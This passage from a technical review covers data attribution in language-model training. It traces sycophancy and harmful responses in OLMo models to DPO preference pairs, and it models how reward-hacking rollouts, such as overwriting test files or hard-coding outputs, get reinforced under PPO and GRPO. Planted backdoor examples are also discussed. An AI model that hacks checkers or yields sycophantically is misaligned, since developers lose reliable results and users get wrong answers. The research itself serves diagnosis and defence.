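Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the language-model judge cost $500. These figures exclude the work of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each from each model, both with and without a formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million responses. That is about four times as many as the dataset contains. The gradient method also depends on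 this step because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge does not.

The largest reduction came from removing whole sources. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models in the pool whose chosen responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, and dropped every pair involving them. With a variant of the probe, this cut the behaviour by about 85%. But it removed at least 92,000 pairs, a quarter of the dataset, and they did not compare it with dropping four models at random.

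A probe can also help find behaviours that nobody suspected. Xiao and Aranguri scored random training pairs against random user prompts, grouped the prompts and pairs with similar scores, and read the groups. In OLMo 3 7B, this led them to a set of role-play prompts on which DPO had raised the harmful response rate from 39.3% to 70.0%. In the web version of the study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, they don't claim that grouping alone would have found the behaviour in OLMo 2. They first noticed it because some prompts in a public dataset had an unusual format.

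### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Blank, Ying and colleagues (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026) tried the same approach on a different behaviour. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then raised objections such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before DPO and 31.6% after it, averaged over 11 objections. The rate stayed at about 33% through the RLVR stage that followed.

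Almost none of the 260,000 preference pairs resemble this behaviour. Only 4% are conversations with several turns. The user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and the model doesn't abandon a correct answer under pressure in any of those 11. A language model reviewed every pair and classified chosen responses as endorsing the user's opinion about as often as rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%). When exactly one response endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the data appear to train the model to correct its users.

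The cause is which model wrote each response. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's answers would be better, but the larger model also gives in to objections far more often (13.6% against 0.6%). Training OLMo on these pairs alone raised its rate to more than a third. Training with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%, but also made OLMo's initial answers worse.

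Blank and colleagues tried 15 pairings of such "teacher" models on the same prompts. They found that ln(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected teachers give in, explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. They motivate this formula with the DPO implicit reward. If one teacher always wins, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the winning and losing teachers' probabilities of writing a response. DPO then favours anything the winner is more likely to write than the loser, including habits nobody meant to reward. Replacing these probabilities with rates of giving in is an approximation.

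The contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than the chosen responses alone. Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other objectives that compare responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

They then tried to find the responsible pairs:

- **Filtering with a probe.** Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs, twice as many as in the OLMo 2 experiment, did not meaningfully reduce the behaviour.
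- **Selecting with a system prompt.** This method scores a pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. With OLMo's own training settings, the top 25,000 pairs made a model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs. Removing them did not help either. On a different preference dataset, the same method did select pairs that increased sycophancy.
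- **Training on random subsets.** With 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate was 14.3%. With 20,000 it was 17.9%, with 50,000 it was 27.3% and with 75,000 it was 31.1%, about the same as for the full dataset.

The last result means that a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without reducing the sycophancy. To bring the rate below 18%, a filter that did no better than chance would have to discard more than 90% of the data, leaving about 20,000 of these pairs. This is a rough extrapolation from the subset results, as no filter in the study brought the rate that low.

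Results from random subsets don't establish on their own that every pair contributes. If 5% of the pairs caused all of the behaviour, a random subset would still contain its share of them, and removing random pairs had little effect in OLMo 2 as well. The argument for a widespread cause therefore depends on the failure of the targeted methods and on the experiments with different teachers.

The probe experiment has some weaknesses. Blank and colleagues took the activations for the DPO model's responses from the DPO model itself, a variant that had worked less well for Xiao and Aranguri (it raised harmful responses to 19% instead of 29%). The answers used to build the probe were probably only a few tokens long, while most training responses are much longer. They also did not try gradient-based filtering, which had done better than the probe at small sizes in OLMo 2. Still, the teacher experiments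 make it unlikely that a better method would find a smaller set of responsible pairs, because the same two models wrote every pair in the half of the data with the strongest effect.

### Concepts and representations

Other researchers have combined activations with influence scores, mostly in supervised fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) modifies the influence function by replacing the loss on a test response with the strength of a concept, such as "evil", in the model's activations. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept, and depends less on the wording of one test response.

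One study fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half of the examples were deliberately bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait, which shows that those examples contributed to it. On Qwen2.5-7B, concept scores beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for the trait "evil", with about the same compute. A simpler score, the dot product of the concept direction with an example's activations, was 20 times faster and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

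Kowal and colleagues also derive simple scores like these from the influence function. They replace two matrices with the identity: the Hessian, and a matrix that describes how parameter changes link the activations on two different inputs. The OLMo 2 probe has a similar form, but it uses the rejected response where their scores use the model's own current answer. This similarity is a reason to expect probes to track influence, but the approximation is crude and the derivation doesn't cover DPO.

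Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also used supervised fine-tuning. Their method, RepT, represents each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's internal state at the first response token. It then ranks training examples by their similarity to the bad output. When they hid a small number of harmful or backdoored examples in a clean dataset, at least 98% of RepT's top 100 were planted examples. For LESS, the figure was 43% to 56% on harmful data and 10% or less on backdoors.

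The planted examples as a group caused the behaviour, since models trained without them rarely or never showed it. But, as with the flipped labels in reward models, finding them doesn't show how much each one contributed. Half of RepT's description concerns the prompt, so a high score may be partly due to two prompts being alike.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment to documents that activate "persona features", which are directions in a model's activations associated with a character. According to Nautiyal's *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), they established a correlation but not a causal contribution. Nautiyal does not name the training stage.

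### Concentrated and diffuse causes

Whether filtering can work depends on how the cause of a behaviour is distributed over the data. Suppose each preference pair adds a small amount to the behaviour, and these amounts add up. The cause is concentrated if a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the behaviour. In OLMo 2, removing 8% of the pairs removed 63% of the behaviour. The cause is diffuse if every pair contributes roughly the same amount. Removing any 23% of the pairs then removes about 23% of the behaviour, and a perfect influence method would give every pair roughly the same score, so a ranking from a real method would consist mostly of estimation error. In OLMo 3, filtering did even less than we would expect if contributions simply added up, because the behaviour levels off after about 75,000 pairs and the dataset has far more.

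Even when a small set of pairs causes the behaviour, those pairs still have to be found. The OLMo 2 pairs were fairly easy to find because they looked like the behaviour they caused, and a language model that read them for toxicity did nearly as well as the probe. Attribution would be most useful for a small set of pairs that look innocent, but neither OLMo study provides such a case. Experiments with planted data, including those that plant behaviours during reinforcement learning, have a concentrated cause by design, so their success rates are little evidence of how well attribution works when the cause is spread across many examples.

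Reward hacking could come from an identifiable set of preference pairs or from a slight bias across the whole dataset. A developer could find and remove the pairs labelled by one careless annotator who always chose the longer answer, but there would be no such set to remove if every annotator slightly preferred longer answers. To check, the developer can retrain one model without the pairs ranked highest by attribution and another without an equal number of random pairs. If the two models behave the same, either the cause is diffuse or the ranking is poor.

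Even when the cause is spread across many pairs, the developer may be able to change its source. Tülu 3 8B, another model from the Allen Institute, learned from pairs written by a mixed pool of models, and its rate of giving in to objections fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which addresses the cause without requiring developers to identify individual bad pairs.

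## What does a rollout cause when the model generates its own training data?

Removing a preference pair leaves the other pairs unchanged, but removing a rollout can change every rollout the model generates afterwards. To define a leave-one-out effect, a researcher therefore has to choose between training on the later rollouts already in the log and letting the changed model generate new ones.

### Two ways to delete a rollout

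A calculation with a toy policy shows how much this decision can matter. Suppose the policy either solves a task honestly or hacks it, and one parameter θ sets the probability of hacking, p = σ(θ). At θ = −4, the policy hacks 1.8% of the time. Suppose one rollout hacks and gets an advantage of 1. With a learning rate of 2, the update adds 2 × (1 − p) to θ, which raises the probability of hacking to 11.5%. If the policy then generates eight more rollouts, the chance that at least one of them hacks is 62.5%, compared with 13.5% without the update.

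Now let the policy train on those eight rollouts in one batch, with an advantage of 1 for each hack and 0 for each honest solution. On average, it ends up hacking 41.3% of the time. Without the first hack, the result depends on the later data:

- If the policy trains on the same eight rollouts, it ends up hacking 18.7% of the time.
- If it generates eight new rollouts, it ends up hacking 3.4% of the time.

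The first hack therefore accounts for either 22.6 or 37.8 percentage points. The 22.6-point figure is too low if the developer wants to know how training would have gone without that hack, because it comes from training the policy on hacks it would probably never have produced.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) calls training on the recorded data "replay" and generating new data a "conditional intervention". The intervention keeps the training history fixed up to and including the rollout in question, cancels that rollout's update, and lets the learner collect new data from then on. The effect is specific to one occurrence of a rollout. The same text can have a different effect in round 10 than in round 500 because it updates a different model.

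Rege shows how the two quantities are related for a small change in a rollout's weight:

interventional influence = average replay influence + Σ Q̇(c) · F(c), for every possible continuation c

A continuation c is one possible record of everything the learner collects after the rollout. F(c) is the value of the target after training on c, and Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes as the rollout gets more weight. With a fixed dataset, the later data don't depend on the model, so Q̇(c) is zero and replay gives the right answer. In reinforcement learning, replay omits the sum over continuations, which accounts for the rollout's effect on what data are collected later.

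The omitted part can even reverse the sign of the influence. Rege's example is a bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") with unknown reward probabilities. Arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 nearly always does. The learner pulls arm 1, is rewarded, becomes more likely to pull arm 1 again, and then makes a second choice. The target is its final probability of choosing arm 1. A reward causes a larger update if the learner was unlikely to pull that arm. With a high learning rate in the second round, the first update therefore lowers the final probability on any fixed record in which the second pull is rewarded, because it shrinks the second update if that pull is arm 1 and enlarges the downward update if it is arm 0. An unrewarded pull leaves the policy unchanged, so the gain from the first update remains, but unrewarded pulls are rare here. When the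 second choice is not fixed, the first update also makes the learner more likely to pull arm 1 in that round, and this effect is larger. If arm 0 gives a reward 95% of the time and the second learning rate is 1.5, Rege's formulas give an influence of −0.017 under replay and +0.225 under intervention.

### What a training log can reveal

Better replay can't fix this in general. Rege proves it with a learner whose internal state is 0 after the first round of every normal run. In the second round, the environment returns a 1 with probability σ(γ × state), where γ is an unknown number. Since the state is always 0, the result is a fair coin toss whatever γ is. The true influence of the first round is γ/4, but it can't be recovered from the logs because they contain no information about how the environment would have responded to a different learner.

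The effect is easier to estimate if the learner affects its future data only through its own choice of actions. The researcher can then reweight each recorded continuation by the ratio of its probability under the changed policy to its probability under the original one, because the unknown parts of the environment cancel out of that ratio. In the toy case, with the first hack deleted, a recorded batch with no hacks gets a weight of 2.31 and a batch with one hack gets a weight of 0.32. This method requires overlap, meaning that the original policy could have generated anything the changed policy might generate.

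RLVR with a fixed list of prompts and a fixed checker appears to meet Rege's condition, since the model affects the data only through its responses. But the reweighting is still difficult in practice. The weight is a product of ratios over every later token, so small differences multiply and a few continuations can dominate the average. The result also concerns the average over many possible continuations, while the log of a single training run contains only one, so the developer has to restart training from a checkpoint several times to get more. If the developer picks new prompts according to the model's current weaknesses, the reweighting also has to include that selection rule.

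### Keeping the experience and changing its reward

A developer who finds a bug in a checker usually fixes the checker instead of deleting rollouts, so the relevant counterfactual is a run in which the model cheats but isn't rewarded for it. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) tests a counterfactual of this kind on a simulated driving agent. The agent keeps a table with a value for each combination of situation and action, and updates one entry after each decision. It is penalized for bad experiences, such as leaving the road or driving too fast near a pedestrian.

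The agent is only a table, so the researchers could replay its training log exactly. They compared the original agent with one that skipped the bad experiences and one that kept them without their penalties. The results table below shows how often each agent reached its goal from 40 starting positions, for the three training stages in which the agents clearly differed.

| Stage | Original | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
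|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the whole experience. An experience without its penalty still contains the ordinary reward for progress along the road, so the agent learns that the dangerous action earns reward.

Irfan and colleagues also traced single decisions. In one case, the agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead, by a margin of 6.14. Skipping one earlier crash off the road changed the margin to −1.49 and reversed the decision. Removing only the penalty for that crash left a margin of 0.48, so the agent still braked. They looked for the cause of 47 such decisions, each made shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 of them, editing a small number of bad experiences, typically one,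 made the original agent choose the same action as the failing agent.

These results come from replay, so they don't show how the agent would have explored if its penalties had changed during training. The researchers also trained each stage only once and didn't compare skipping bad experiences with skipping an equal number of ordinary ones. In the full task, the bad experiences were 22% of all updates, and many decisions were nearly tied, so removing any 22% might have done some damage.

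The distinction also applies to rewarded hacks. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.3, so its advantage is 0.7. Deleting the rollout removes its push towards hacking, whereas changing its reward to 0 makes the advantage −0.3, which pushes the policy away from hacking. A developer therefore can't use the estimated effect of deleting a rollout as an estimate of the effect of fixing the checker.

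### Deriving an influence score for rollouts

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives an influence score that includes a sample's effect on later data. It starts from PPO, which collects a batch of data in each round and takes several training steps on it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already scored PPO data within a single round, while RL-IF follows a sample's effect across rounds. A sample is one action in one situation in the control tasks, and a prompt with a response in the language-model experiment.

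The quantity to estimate is RL-LOO, a leave-one-out effect for reinforcement learning. If θ is the final policy and θ₋ is the final policy after removing a sample z from one training step, then

RL-LOO(z; f) = f(θ₋) − f(θ)

where f is the attribution target. After the removal, the policy continues to train and generates its own new data, so this is an intervention in Rege's sense. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper at ICLR 2026 by four of the same researchers, had used a replay version that keeps the later data fixed.

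Measuring RL-LOO directly would require a new training run for every sample. RL-IF instead tracks the small change Δ in the parameters θ caused by removing a sample. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which each training step subtracts (η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(θ, x) from θ, where η is the learning rate, b is the minibatch size and ℓ is the PPO loss.

1. **Remove the sample.** Without z, its part of the update is missing. The displacement is Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(θ, z).
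2. **Continue the round.** The remaining training steps use data that the policy has already collected. Each one changes the displacement to AΔ, with A = I − (η/b)H, where I is the identity matrix and H is the sum of the Hessians of the loss over the minibatch. This is the optimisation effect. It arises because the displaced policy has slightly different gradients on the same data.
3. **Start a new round.** The displaced policy now also generates different data. Each training step changes the displacement to AΔ + BΔ₀, where Δ₀ is the displacement at the start of the round, when the policy collects its batch. The term BΔ₀ is the sampling effect.
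4. **Compute the score.** At the end of training, RL-IF = ∇f(θ)ᵀΔ.

The matrix B is

B = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(θ, x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the minibatch and P(x) is the probability that the policy generates x. To see what it does, multiply it by Δ₀. The product ∇log P(x)ᵀΔ₀ is roughly the relative change in the probability of x. If it is 0.1, the displaced policy is about 10% more likely to generate x, so the formula counts the update from x 10% more.

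The algorithm starts with the gradient of the target at the end of training and carries it backwards through the recorded training steps. This gives the scores of all samples in a single pass without building these matrices, but it needs the data and parameters from every step.

Liu and colleagues used a stand-in for the final policy's expected reward as the target, with the sign reversed, so a negative score marks a sample whose removal should raise the reward. This target would not find reward hacking, because a hack that fools the checker raises the measured reward and so counts as a helpful sample. But the derivation works for any smooth target, so a developer could use the log-probability of a known hack instead. Experiments that plant a behaviour during reinforcement learning can test whether such a target finds the right rollouts.

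### Comparing the scores with retraining

Liu and colleagues computed the LDS for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, they retrained 32 times without the subset, letting the policy generate new data. The table compares full RL-IF, RL-IF without the sampling effect (B set to zero), and TracIn.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RL-IF, full | 0.192 | 0.218 |
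| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect is often small enough to ignore. But the test covers only two consecutive rounds, so a removed sample could affect at most one later batch. The scores are also low, with standard errors of about 0.03 for both forms of RL-IF, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement.

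The result was different on a third task, FrozenLake, in which an agent has to cross a small grid without falling into holes. The researchers removed samples one at a time and compared the scores with the measured effects, again over two rounds. The correlation was 0.687 for full RL-IF, 0.461 for RL-IF without the sampling effect and 0.538 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the full version's advantage is suggestive at best. Liu and colleagues note that FrozenLake used a learning rate 50 times that of the robot tasks and has a much flatter loss surface.

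Local scores, which look only one round ahead, can also be biased. In LunarLander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, some samples that steadied the lander looked harmful in the short term but helped over several rounds. Local scores generally overrated samples from late in an episode. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the same happens in language models. If it does, local scores would overrate the end of a rollout, such as the submission of a hacked answer, compared with the earlier reasoning that led to it.

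### Filtering rollouts

Liu and colleagues used the optimisation-only scores to build a filtering method called RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the reward falls, and scores all the data from those rounds. It then discards the most harmful samples (10% in most experiments), returns to the policy from before those rounds, and trains again on the remaining data.

Across six control tasks, RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to match standard PPO. It also beat a filter based on local scores in every task, though that filter saved about a third of the rollouts. Scoring and retraining add 62% to 128% to each round's computing time. RINSE took less total time than standard PPO in four tasks and more in two. It makes most sense when collecting data takes a lot of time or money.

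The language-model experiment trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model from 2021, to write less toxic 30-token continuations, using a hate-speech classifier for the reward. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the local filter, even though each round took about 1.5 times as long as in standard training. The researchers measured toxicity with a second classifier in case the model had only learned to exploit the first. The second classifier's scores may not be reliable, because it comes from a toolkit for Danish and the test prompts are English comments from Wikipedia.

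These experiments show that the scores are useful for choosing data, but not that they measure what each rollout caused. RINSE retrains on recorded data within each window, so replay is close to the counterfactual it needs. A developer who wants to know why a model started hacking usually needs the intervention instead.

### When the sampling effect is large

Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the sampling effect over H later rounds. The bound is eᵅHᵅ − 1 times a measure of the size of the optimisation effect, where α grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the policy's behaviour to its parameters. Over five rounds, the bound is about 3% of that measure for α = 0.01, 30% for α = 0.1 and more than 1,200% for α = 1, so it guarantees a relatively small sampling effect only if α is small. It also assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion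 to the number of rounds since the sample. They measured several of the quantities that determine α in three control tasks, but not in a language model.

Rege has a similar result for a two-armed bandit. The gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learning rate is small and the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Rare hacks come close to violating the second condition because their probabilities are near 0. The bound contains the factor 1/c³, where c is the smallest distance between a probability and 0 or 1, so it is about 2,700 times looser for an action with a probability of 1.8% than for one at 25%.

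The toy case's learning rate of 2 exaggerates the sampling effect. With a learning rate of 0.02, the sampling effect of the first hack over the next eight rollouts is only about 0.3% of its optimisation effect. But each extra hack makes further hacks more likely, and over the next 800 rollouts the sampling effect grows to nearly 40% of the optimisation effect. This approximation treats hacks as arriving at their expected rate. A test over two rounds could therefore find almost no sampling effect in a training run where it eventually matters a lot. Real runs differ from the toy case in many ways, and Liu and colleagues leave open when sampling effects become dominant.

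Even the full version of RL-IF could miss the effect in a single run, because B can only reweight logged rollouts. At the original learning rate of 2, the eight rollouts after the first hack have a 37.5% chance of containing no further hack. In that case B is zero and RL-IF estimates no sampling effect, although the first hack made each later rollout about six times as likely to be a hack. If the log does contain one further hack, B is 1.56 and A is 0.80 (for a plain policy-gradient loss), so the sampling effect appears to be about twice the optimisation effect. Generating several batches from the same checkpoint and averaging B over them should give a steadier estimate. This proposal is untested and would require many batches if hacks are very rare.

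## How are rollouts scored in language-model reinforcement learning?

Tracking a rollout's effect through every later round requires the data and parameters from every training step, which few developers keep. Most methods for language models therefore measure the effect only up to the end of the current round, or of a single training step. In their conference talk slides, Hu and colleagues ask which experience most helps or harms the agent at its current stage of training. This is easier to answer than what would have happened without a given rollout.

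### Choosing a unit, a target and a checkpoint

The unit that receives a score in language-model training is usually one rollout with its prompt, but *Behavior Injection* (2025) scores a prompt together with all of its rollouts. A researcher could also score single tokens, though GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains. If three lines of a program overwrite the test file, they get the same advantage as the forty lines of ordinary code around them. A token also can't be removed without affecting the rest of the response, because the model conditioned every later token on it. The largest unit is a whole training round. A researcher can measure its effect without gradients by computing the target at the checkpoints before and after the round and subtracting.

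For reward hacking, the natural target is again the log-probability of a known hack, not expected reward. A target averaged over a validation set depends on the quality of that set. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which filters PPO rollouts by gradient dot products, names this dependence as its main limitation.

The choice of checkpoint matters because the same behaviour can have different causes at different times. Hu and colleagues followed a simulated driver as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the highest-scoring records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, these records came mostly from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Once the agent had learned the behaviour, the scores were mostly noise. Nobody has shown that language models go through these phases, but if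 hacks develop this way, a developer should score rollouts from the rounds in which the hack's probability was rising. The developer can find those rounds by computing the hack's log-probability at each saved checkpoint.

### Scoring one round of PPO

Within a round of PPO the data are fixed, so Hu and colleagues treat each round as a small supervised problem. Their unit is a record in the buffer, the store of data that the policy has just collected. A record holds a situation s, the action a, the reward, the action's log-probability, the estimated value and the advantage Â. They use two targets:

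f_action(θ) = log π(a|s)

f_return(θ) = average of Â(s, a) · log π(a|s) over a reference set of records

The action target measures how inclined the policy is to take one particular action. The return target is a stand-in for expected reward, and it rises when better-than-average actions become more likely. The reference set is the buffer itself, so scoring requires no extra data. The influence score of a record z is

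I(z) = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇J(θⱼ, z), for every training step j in the round that uses z

where J is the PPO objective. This is TracIn restricted to one round, without the learning rate. A positive score means that training on the record pushed the target up.

Their filtering method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), repeats four steps:

1. Collect a buffer with the current policy.
2. Score every record with the return target, using only the parameters from the start of the round.
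3. Discard a set share of the records with negative scores, starting with the lowest.
4. Train on the remaining records and collect the next buffer with the updated policy.

In six control tasks, IIF matched standard PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds and reached PPO's best performance in 29% to 72% less time. Discarding a similar number of records at random made training worse than standard PPO. The improvement depends on how much IIF discards. In LunarLander, discarding an eighth of the negative records reduced the rounds needed by 28% on average, compared with 9% for discarding all of them. Hu and colleagues tried several shares and reported the best for each task, so a developer who has to pick the share in advance would probably see a somewhat smaller improvement.

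In FrozenLake, the harmful records with the lowest scores often had an advantage with the wrong sign, such as a positive advantage for a step away from the goal. PPO's value network causes these errors because it only estimates the expected reward. In a reward hack, the advantage can be accurate for the reward the checker gave, but the reward itself is wrong.

### Detoxifying a language model

For language models, Hu and colleagues treated each prompt and its response as a single record. Their target was the log-probability of the whole response, weighted by the advantage at its last token. The task, which Liu and colleagues later adopted, was to detoxify GPT-Neo 2.7B, with 109 rounds of 256 responses each.

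IIF discarded about half of the responses, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, including 2 seconds to compute the scores. IIF matched the reward of standard PPO in a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time, then converged at a higher reward in about a quarter of standard PPO's training time. Toxicity on separate prompts also fell faster, according to the same questionable Danish classifier. With the original return target, training still sped up at first but levelled off at about the same reward as standard PPO.

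### Agreement with the rest of the batch

At the start of a round, clipping has no effect, and a record's contribution to the policy gradient is g(z) = Â · ∇log π(a|s). The gradient of the return target is the average of these contributions over the buffer. A record's score is therefore the dot product of its own gradient with that average, and the record counts as harmful if the dot product is negative.

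Suppose a buffer has eight successful rollouts and the model has two parameters. Six rollouts are hacks that each push the parameters by (1, 0), and two are honest solutions that each push them by (−0.5, 1). The average push is (0.625, 0.25). If each rollout's score is the dot product of its push with this average, each hack scores 0.625 and each honest solution scores −0.0625. A filter that removes rollouts with negative scores would therefore remove the honest solutions and keep the hacks.

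Other methods share this form. *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's score as the effect of its removal on the final training reward, and approximates this by how well the example's gradient aligns with the average gradient over all training examples. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approximation within each batch and then gives well-aligned examples more weight. This improved results on multimodal reasoning benchmarks by roughly 1% to 6% and added 1.2% to training time. The paper proves a bound on the approximation error, but the bound and the score are both proportional to the learning rate, so a small learning rate doesn't guarantee a small error relative to the score.

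A separate validation set partly avoids the majority problem. In *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare each rollout's gradient with the gradient on eight validation prompts about harmlessness or helpfulness, and discard the lowest-scoring 15% of rollouts. They tested the method with PPO, GRPO and a third algorithm on models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. On average, it reached standard training's best reward in 18% to 22% fewer steps. But a reward model also scores the answers to the validation prompts, so if it overrates padded answers, it will overrate them on the validation set too.

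### One success in a group of four

GRPO adds a complication that PPO doesn't have, because each rollout's advantage depends on the others in its group. For one prompt with G rollouts, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient at the first training step after sampling is

∇J = (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ sᵢ, with Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and sᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of its tokens, averaged over the length of the response.

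Four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433, which give the advantages in the second column below. (With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5, and the argument is the same.) The other columns show the advantages recomputed with one rollout missing.

| Rollout | Advantage | Without rollout 1 | Without rollout 2 |
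|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reward 1) | 1.73 | – | 1.41 |
| 2 (reward 0) | −0.58 | 0 | – |
| 3 (reward 0) | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 4 (reward 0) | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |

Without the successful rollout, the other three have equal rewards and produce no gradient. (The formula gives 0/0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the result is 0.) The successful rollout's own term in the gradient is 0.433 s₁. Its leave-one-out effect on this update is the entire gradient, which is 0.433 times s₁ minus the average of s₂, s₃ and s₄, with the subtraction done first. A score computed from the rollout's own gradient omits the terms in s₂, s₃ and s₄.

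Now suppose that rollout 1 is a hack that returns hard-coded outputs, and the other three are honest attempts that failed. Let the target be the log-probability of an honest attempt. The hack's gradient has a dot product of 0.1 with the target gradient, since both responses share some ordinary code, and each honest attempt has a dot product of 0.6. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the scores are:

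- **The hack's own gradient:** 0.433 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the hack appears to have made honest attempts slightly more likely.
- **Each honest attempt:** −0.144 × 0.6 = −0.09, so the honest attempts appear to have made honesty less likely.
- **The hack's leave-one-out effect:** 0.433 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.22, so the hack made honest attempts less likely.

The four scores add up to the correct total for the update, but they attribute it to the wrong rollouts. The honest attempts had negative advantages only because the hack raised the average reward.

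Gradient scores correctly predict the effect of dropping one rollout's term from the update while keeping the other advantages fixed, as a filter does when it discards rollouts after computing their advantages. But a developer tracing a hack usually wants to know what would have happened if the model had never produced that rollout, which would also change the other advantages. Correcting for this in a single update takes little extra compute. Once the dot product of each sᵢ with the target gradient is known, the researcher can recompute the advantages without any one rollout and sum the terms again. This correction is derived mathematically and has not been tested.

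In this group, deleting the hack and correcting its reward to 0 have the same effect, because both leave all the rewards equal. The effects differ in a group with rewards of 1 for a hack, 1 for an honest solution and 0 for two failures. Deleting the hack raises the honest solution's advantage from 1 to 1.41, while correcting the hack's reward raises it to 1.73 and gives the hack an advantage of −0.58. After a deletion, a real run would also draw a fourth rollout, which might be another hack, instead of training on three.

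### Scoring prompts without new rollouts

Scoring whole prompts avoids the problem with groups, because removing a prompt removes all of its rollouts and leaves the advantages for other prompts unchanged. It also lets the developer choose prompts before generating any rollouts. Choosing early matters more in RLVR than in the detoxification task, where generating 30-token responses took under 2 seconds of an 88-second round. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, generating a batch took 320 seconds and computing its gradients took 36. Discarding half of the rollouts after generation would save only about 5% of the combined time.

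The difficulty is that a prompt's policy gradient depends on what the current model would answer. Zhu and colleagues avoid generating new answers by reusing old ones. Before training, the starting model π₀ writes several rollouts for every prompt, and the checker grades them. At a later checkpoint with parameters θ, the estimated gradient for a prompt x is

ĝ(θ, x) = average over rollouts and tokens of Â · ∇(π_θ(token) / π₀(token))

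where Â comes from the rewards of the stored rollouts. The ratio adjusts for how much more or less likely each token has become. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response would be exact but as unstable as Rege's reweighting, so Zhu and colleagues correct each token separately. The approximation relies on the current model staying close to the starting model, which the KL penalty in GRPO encourages.

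Zhu and colleagues compress the gradients by keeping a random subset of the entries and multiplying it by a random matrix (a random projection) to get a much shorter vector. Surprisingly, discarding most of the entries before projecting made the result more accurate. They measured how many of each gradient's nearest neighbours (the most similar 10%) were still nearest neighbours after compression. The figure was about 13% when they projected the full gradient, hardly better than chance, and nearly 80% when they first kept a tenth of the entries. They suspect that the projection amplifies rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. In the training runs they kept 1% of the entries.

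The training method CROPI scores each prompt by the cosine similarity between the prompt's compressed gradient and the summed gradient of up to 100 validation problems. It trains with GRPO on the top-scoring 10% of prompts, then rescores all the prompts after 100 or 200 training steps. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and 47,000 mathematics problems, training on the full dataset took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI to reach the same accuracy on the targeted benchmarks. Including the time for scoring, CROPI reached 70% accuracy 2.17 times as fast.

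Despite these ratios, the accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, because the learning curve is nearly flat by then. After 24 hours, accuracy was 69.9% with CROPI and 69.3% with standard GRPO. The best accuracy within 2,000 steps was 71.1% with CROPI and 70.2% with GRPO.

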